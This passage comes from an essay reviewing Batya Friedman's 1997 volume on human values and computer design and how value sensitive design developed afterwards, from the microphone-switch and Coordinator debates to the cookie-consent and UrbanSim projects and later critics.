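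The loss of an Iranian airliner in 1988 shows that this worry is realistic. The American warship *Vincennes* mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification, because their captains thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew better information.

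### Should computers act like people?

Friedman and Kahn want designers to avoid making computers imitate people. They favour "direct manipulation", such as dragging a file to a picture of a trash can, because it makes obvious who is acting. Several other chapters in Part II study or defend the opposite approach.

Clifford Nass and colleagues review evidence that people apply social rules to computers. In an experiment from their 1994 paper "Computers Are Social Actors", people took a lesson on a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when the same computer asked the questions than when another one did, as if they were being polite to it. But when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023, the effect did not appear. She suggested that people may respond this way only to emerging technology. Designers therefore cannot assume that the tendency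 is permanent, although the 2023 result may not apply to machines that hold conversations.

Lee Sproull, Sara Kiesler and colleagues compared a talking face on a screen with plain text. People attributed personality traits to the face, found it more arousing and presented themselves to it in a better light. The last effect could be a serious drawback for a clinic that wants honest answers about how much its patients drink.

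Brenda Laurel defends giving software agents a character, partly because a well-designed character could make a complicated program easier to understand. She argues that people are good at predicting what a character will do from its traits, as they do when they watch a play.

The disagreement is about whether designers should build on people's tendency to treat computers socially or try to discourage it. Friedman and Millett thought their interviews were a reason for caution and wanted systems to make clear that a person is responsible for the consequences.

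*Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, an essay from outside the book, distinguishes a program's ability to adapt from its portrayal as an animate being. A mail filter, for example, can learn its user's habits without looking like a butler. Friedman and Kahn's case is strongest against a human appearance that adds nothing useful. But removing that appearance would not solve the whole problem, since doctors could defer to APACHE even though it had no face.

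### The missing switch

Sometimes people lose control of a system because its designers left out the controls. John Tang's chapter, "Eliminating a Hardware Switch: Weighing Economics and Values in a Design Decision", is about a workstation from a leading American hardware company that had no simple switch for turning off its microphone. Users could not easily get a moment's privacy during a video conference or guard against eavesdropping.

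Software controls save a company money because it has to buy, fit and test a physical switch for every machine it sells, while copying software costs almost nothing. The budget shows this saving but not the loss of privacy. A switch that cuts the microphone's circuit works whatever the software is doing, so users do not have to trust the software as they would with an on-screen button.

Leaving out an off switch can also leave users to devise their own workarounds. The colleague in Friedman and Nissenbaum's story, whose video-conferencing equipment had no off switches, attached an index card to his camera so he could flip it over the lens. He then sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

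No chapter of the book has user autonomy in its title, but Friedman and Nissenbaum used Tang's case to illustrate a framework for it. They identified four aspects of a system that can support or undermine a user's autonomy:

| Aspect | How a system can undermine autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It lacks a function that the user needs | The microphone has no off switch |
| Complexity | The function exists but is too hard to use | A simple result takes a long sequence of keystrokes |
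| Knowledge of how the system works | It hides something the user needs to know | A mail filter deletes messages without showing its rules |
| Accurate information | It gives the user a false impression | The text on a software package misdescribes the product |

Adding capabilities usually makes a system more complex, so giving users every possible control can leave them with less control. Participants at a workshop on the framework suggested starting users with a small but powerful set of functions and letting them reach the rest later. This would not have helped with the microphone, because the workstation had no microphone switch to make available later.

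Workshop participants also discussed a program that taught US Navy students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps worked, and students who explored them understood the plant well. But the Navy had good reasons for wanting them to learn one standard procedure. Crews change often, and people under stress may be more likely to complete a fixed routine. The participants accepted that designers must sometimes limit autonomy, for instance to keep people safe.

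### Labelling messages at work

An employer may also want workers to follow a standard procedure when they write to each other. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores developed The Coordinator, a message system in which users labeled each message by its purpose, such as making a request or a promise, and entered how it related in time to other actions. The program could then track who had agreed to do what and warn of possible breakdowns.

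The Coordinator's design drew on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. Someone who says "I'll send the report on Friday" has made a commitment as well as a statement. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, the conference version of her chapter, argued that building this theory into software brought "an agenda of discipline and control". She pointed out that the meaning of a remark often develops as others respond. A manager's "Could you look at this sometime?" may become an order or a passing thought, depending on the response. The Coordinator made the sender choose a category at the start and kept a record that colleagues could later use against each other.

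In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied that she had mistaken a practical tool for a full theory of human behaviour. He compared the tool to bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying for supplies out of it, but needed proper records as the business grew. Winograd argued that people in a large organisation, who may never meet, likewise need shared categories to keep track of their commitments.

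This is a good argument for some structure, but bookkeeping is also a form of control. Winograd mentions that his grandfather became more cautious about employees pocketing money. That may be a good reason to keep accounts, but doing so raises the same conflict with privacy as the log of changes in Maryland's juvenile justice system.

Winograd conceded more than the tone of his reply suggests. He agreed that explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others. Systems that used them had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that the people whose work the categories describe must help create them, and that no set of categories captures everything that matters. The remaining disagreement is largely about who chooses the categories and whether a worker can refuse them.

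Malone (1994), in *Commentary on Suchman article and Winograd response*, cites his own work on semi-structured messages and on Oval, a "radically tailorable" tool for cooperative work. Semi-structured messages combine fixed fields with free text. Such work suggests a possible compromise in which the software offers categories but lets users change them. Friedman and Nissenbaum's workshop also cited Oval as a system that people could adapt to their own purposes. But that freedom has limits in a large organisation, because colleagues can't rely on shared labels if everyone changes them.

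In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), her reply to Winograd and the other commentators, Suchman said that her critique started from the idea that people who design such systems also design organisational life. Winograd's examples support this idea. The same labels that help an engineering division may get in the way of a research laboratory, so whoever chooses them is making a decision about how people will work.

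### Roads that record travel

Philip Agre and Christine Mailloux's chapter is about systems whose users have even less say. In the early 1990s, companies, governments and research institutions were planning "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", which would collect tolls, help regulate commercial vehicles, give drivers traffic information and perhaps eventually drive the cars. Some designs required vast amounts of data on where individuals travelled, as Agre and Harbs explain in the 1994 version.

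The danger was hard to discuss sensibly because it depended on what a future government might do with the data, and speculation about that easily became utopian or dystopian. Agre and his co-author tried to make the question more concrete by looking at the institutions involved: the computer profession, standards bodies, marketing organisations, the legal system and government agencies. They argued that privacy depends on both the equipment in the car and how these institutions interact with the technology.

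A toll system shows why technical standards matter. Suppose a standard requires every car to transmit a permanent identification number. Each toll operator can then record individual journeys, and marketers or police may later ask for the records. If the standard instead allows anonymous prepaid tags, an operator can collect the same toll without knowing who is driving. Once thousands of roadside readers follow one standard, changing it becomes expensive, and a single designer who cares about privacy can do little.

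Friedman and Nissenbaum's colleague could cover his microphone with a felt bag, but a driver who covers a toll tag may get a fine. Individual controls are therefore not enough for this kind of system, and people who want privacy on the road need a say in the standards and laws before the tag readers are installed.

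## How was the book received, and what did it do for value sensitive design?

Michael L. Gordon reviewed the book in *Computing Reviews* in September 1999. CSLI's page for the book quotes him as calling it "interesting and important" and saying that the chapter on bugs and accountability alone justified a trip to the bookstore. Schweitzer's listing quotes only two words, "Hot stuff," from Michael Swaine in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine. Publishers and booksellers choose extracts to sell books, so these two may leave out reservations the reviewers had. Gordon's praise is more specific, though the chapter he picked, Nissenbaum's, was a reprint.

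Julie Jacko also reviewed the book in 1999, in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. Four years later she co-edited *The Human-Computer Interaction Handbook*, which included a chapter by Friedman and Kahn on human values, ethics and design, according to Value Sensitive Design's *Publications*. The editors of this general handbook thought the subject deserved 25 pages, but that doesn't show what Jacko thought of the 1997 book.

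Later citations show more about how researchers used the book, but they are hard to count because so many of its chapters had appeared elsewhere. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning cite Tang's chapter on privacy and Thomas's on making technology usable by everyone, and count both as examples of value sensitive design. They cite Suchman and Winograd on autonomy in the 1994 journal versions, and the 1996 article on bias. A count of references to the book would miss the citations of these earlier versions. The papers from 2026 that use Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories of bias show that the categories have lasted, but not that people still read the book.

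Some of the book's lessons reappear without a citation. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to make sure people can turn off any protocol that releases information about them and be confident it is off. The missing microphone switch in Tang's chapter raised the same problem.

Accountability later took on a different meaning from the one Nissenbaum gave it. In a table of values that system design often affects, Friedman and colleagues define it as the properties that let others trace an action to a particular person or institution. A log of user names would meet this definition but fall short of what Nissenbaum wanted, because it would show who pressed a button without establishing who was at fault.

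### From the book to a laboratory

Friedman and Hendry give the book a modest place in their history of value sensitive design. They mention it after the 1992 paper and the 1996 article, and their list of four earlier overviews of the approach omits it, beginning with the 2003 handbook chapter. Friedman is writing about her own work, but that gave her more reason to exaggerate the book's importance than to play it down.

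They present the approach as a response to gaps in four research communities. Philosophers in computer ethics clarified moral problems, and social scientists studied what happened when organisations adopted computers, but neither group gave designers much guidance. Researchers on computer-supported cooperative work did design systems, as did the mostly Scandinavian practitioners of participatory design, who involved workers in designing the technology they would use. At the time, both of these groups concentrated on the workplace. Friedman's book had already crossed these boundaries by including Nissenbaum's philosophy, a debate about office software and a study of toll roads.

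The US National Science Foundation funded two workshops to turn this shared interest into a research programme. Five people met in Washington, DC, in May 1999 to set an agenda, and three of them (Friedman, Nissenbaum and Winograd) had written for the book. For the second workshop, in Seattle in September 2000, Friedman and Hendry list 28 participants, including six of the book's contributors: Friedman, Kahn, Nass, Nissenbaum, Thomas and Winograd.

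This continuity is real but partial. The other 23 contributors are not on the list. They include Suchman and Agre, who had written most critically about the institutions behind computer systems, and Millett, even though she worked with Friedman on the laboratory's first major project. Friedman was also the only contributor to the book at a 2016 meeting in Leiden, where 41 people planned the approach's next decade.

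The laboratory dates from 1999, when Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington. Around 2000, its members decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or group of people, because they thought variety would expose weaknesses in value sensitive design. Their later subjects included heart implants, mobile phones for homeless young people, and an archive of interviews about the Rwanda tribunal.

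Other researchers were working on similar questions. *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, Shilton's review of thirty years of research on values in design, begins with criticism from related disciplines, to which researchers in human-computer interaction then responded. Friedman's volume was an early part of that response.

### Three kinds of investigation

The book contained philosophical analysis, interviews and accounts of particular designs, but mostly in separate chapters. The laboratory's main addition was a procedure for combining them in one project. It has three parts:

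- A conceptual investigation asks whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, and defines those values carefully.
- An empirical investigation studies the people involved, including any difference between what they say and what they do.
- A technical investigation examines which values a technology's features support or hinder, or builds new features to support them.

A team can start with any of the three, and the results of one should change the others. Friedman and Hendry identify a study of web browsers, begun in 1999, as the first robust use of the full method. The study concerned cookies, small records that websites store in a visitor's browser and can use to save the person's preferences but also to track what they do. Friedman and colleagues cite figures from 2000 showing that 59% of the sites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for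 their consent, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

The team first set out five criteria for informed consent, drawing partly on the rules for medical and psychological research. A site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them. The user must also be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to accept or refuse.

They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default and gave users little information about the harm a cookie might do.

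Next, the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar showed each new cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and users could click on an entry to learn more about the cookie or manage it. Tests during development showed that if a browser asks for consent too often, people stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote. The five criteria didn't cover this problem, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction.

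This last step is the best evidence that the combination is useful, because the philosophical analysis had not produced the sixth criterion and a usability test alone would not have shown why it mattered for consent. The project also went further than Tang's chapter, which explained a design decision without changing the product. But the researchers had public funding and could alter Mozilla's code without asking a company to pay for it, so they did not have to solve the problem of a designer whose employer wants to save money on a switch.

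### Stakeholders and contested values

Later work made Shneiderman and Rose's distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders a routine part of design. Friedman and Hendry apply it to roles rather than to people, so one person can be both kinds of stakeholder. A police officer is a direct stakeholder when she uses a patrol car's video camera and an indirect one when a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk.

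In an experiment with artificial windows, Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues put a large screen in an office and showed a live view of a plaza with a fountain. They compared the screen with a real window and a blank wall, measuring people's heart rates and their performance on various tasks. Friedman and colleagues report early results in which people looked at the screen as often as at the window, but the real window helped them recover better from mild stress.

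The team also surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30, because the camera was filming people in the plaza without their knowledge. More women than men were concerned about the invasion of privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. These findings do not settle whether the screens are acceptable, but they identify who would be worse off if the screens were used to make the office more pleasant.

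The laboratory faced the book's problem of contested values most directly in UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its users may want walkable neighbourhoods, cheap housing, room for business or less government, and no program can satisfy them all. Borning and his colleagues built in a commitment to fairness, accountability and democracy. They left other values to users, who could choose the indicators that mattered to them, such as the amount of farmland lost each year.

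Even this arrangement required technical choices with moral consequences. A model of car travel can divide a city into fairly large areas, but a model of walking needs much smaller ones. If the team had kept the large areas, people who cared about walking could not have used UrbanSim to answer their questions, and the model would have favoured drivers without anyone deciding that it should.

This is a better answer to the problem of disagreement than anything in the 1997 book, because it lets opponents use the same tool. It works partly because UrbanSim only makes predictions. A toll road's designers, by contrast, have to decide whether it records drivers' names, and they cannot leave that choice to each citizen.

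The laboratory also turned its experience into methods that others could learn. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14, and Friedman and Hendry described 17 two years later. In one method, "value dams and flows", designers look for features that many people favour and for features that even a few people strongly oppose, since the latter may block the use of a system. Another is a pack of Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to consider, for example, a person who has several roles. The book had offered principles and examples, and its closest equivalent to such a method was the social impact statement.

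How well the methods work is less clear. Friedman and Hendry explain that they made their case with "proof-of-concept" projects so that sceptics would have to argue with things that existed. The projects show that such design is possible, but not that a team using the approach will produce a better system than an equally careful team without it. Showing that would require comparing such teams.

### Critics of the approach

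Most of the published criticism dates from 2007 onwards and concerns the later method, so it does not necessarily apply to the book. Critics often complain that early texts on value sensitive design listed values such as trust and privacy without defining "value". This is a fair criticism of Friedman's report on the 1999 workshop but not of the book. Friedman writes in her introduction, which she and Hendry quote, that her preference for tea over soda is a personal value and not the kind the book is about. The book was "principally concerned with values that deal with human welfare and justice". She kept the broader term "human values" because personal tastes and social conventions can become moral matters, as when someone wears a bathrobe to a dignitary's funeral.

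The definition then became looser. In 2006, Friedman and colleagues defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and their examples included morning tea. Friedman and Hendry restored some of the original emphasis by adding "with a focus on ethics and morality". But a 2021 article on urban technology, listed by TU Delft, still criticises the vague way this literature describes values. The 1997 definition was narrower and probably more useful to a designer who must decide what deserves time and money.

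Critics have also objected to the lists of values. In a 2003 chapter, Friedman and Kahn discussed twelve values and suggested that they had "a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that such a list could favour the values researchers already studied over those of the people affected. Friedman and Hendry reply that the wording was unfortunate, since "they" was meant to refer to human values in general, and that without any list each team would have to start from nothing. Their reply is reasonable, but a list drawn up before anyone has met the stakeholders carries much the same risk that Suchman saw in The Coordinator's ready-made categories.

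The most persistent dispute is over whether any values are universal. Friedman and two colleagues held that some are, though not all, and that cultures express them differently. They presented this as a finding of psychology and anthropology. Inuit families in an igloo, for instance, have conventions that protect some kinds of privacy without separate rooms. Six years later Borning, one of the two colleagues, and Michael Muller argued for a more moderate position. They worried that people who believe in universal values may come to see their own group as the guardian of those values, and they wanted each project team to take and defend its own view. Friedman and Hendry now say that value sensitive design gives no definitive answer to the question.

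Some philosophers think value sensitive design makes too few ethical commitments. Anders Albrechtslund objected in 2007 that without an ethical theory the method could serve harmful values as easily as good ones, and Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it could not distinguish moral values from mere preferences. Friedman and Hendry answer that a team can adopt a theory to suit its project. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used care ethics, which stresses relationships and responsibilities, to assess robots for elderly people, and Mary Cummings used just war theory for a missile system's controls. A theory can guide a single team's reasoning, but this answer does not help when two teams choose different theories for the same product. Friedman and Hendry also acknowledge that their stakeholder analysis provides no principled way to weigh one group's interests against another's, and that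 the approach has not explicitly dealt with differences in power.

Another criticism is that value sensitive design was too closely tied to one laboratory. For years this was largely true, since nearly all the projects published before 2006 involved Friedman or people who had worked with her. Even the name looked like a brand at first. Friedman and Hendry recount that it began with capital letters and a hyphen, then lost the hyphen and finally the capitals as other people took it up. A Google Scholar search found 460 works from 2010 that contain the phrase and 935 from 2016, including some that only mention it in passing.

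Most of the projects have still been in Western cities. Companies are harder to assess because they seldom publish how they design things. The IEEE, a professional engineering body, drew on value sensitive design in a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns, but Friedman and Hendry wrote in 2019 that industry had yet to adopt the approach widely.
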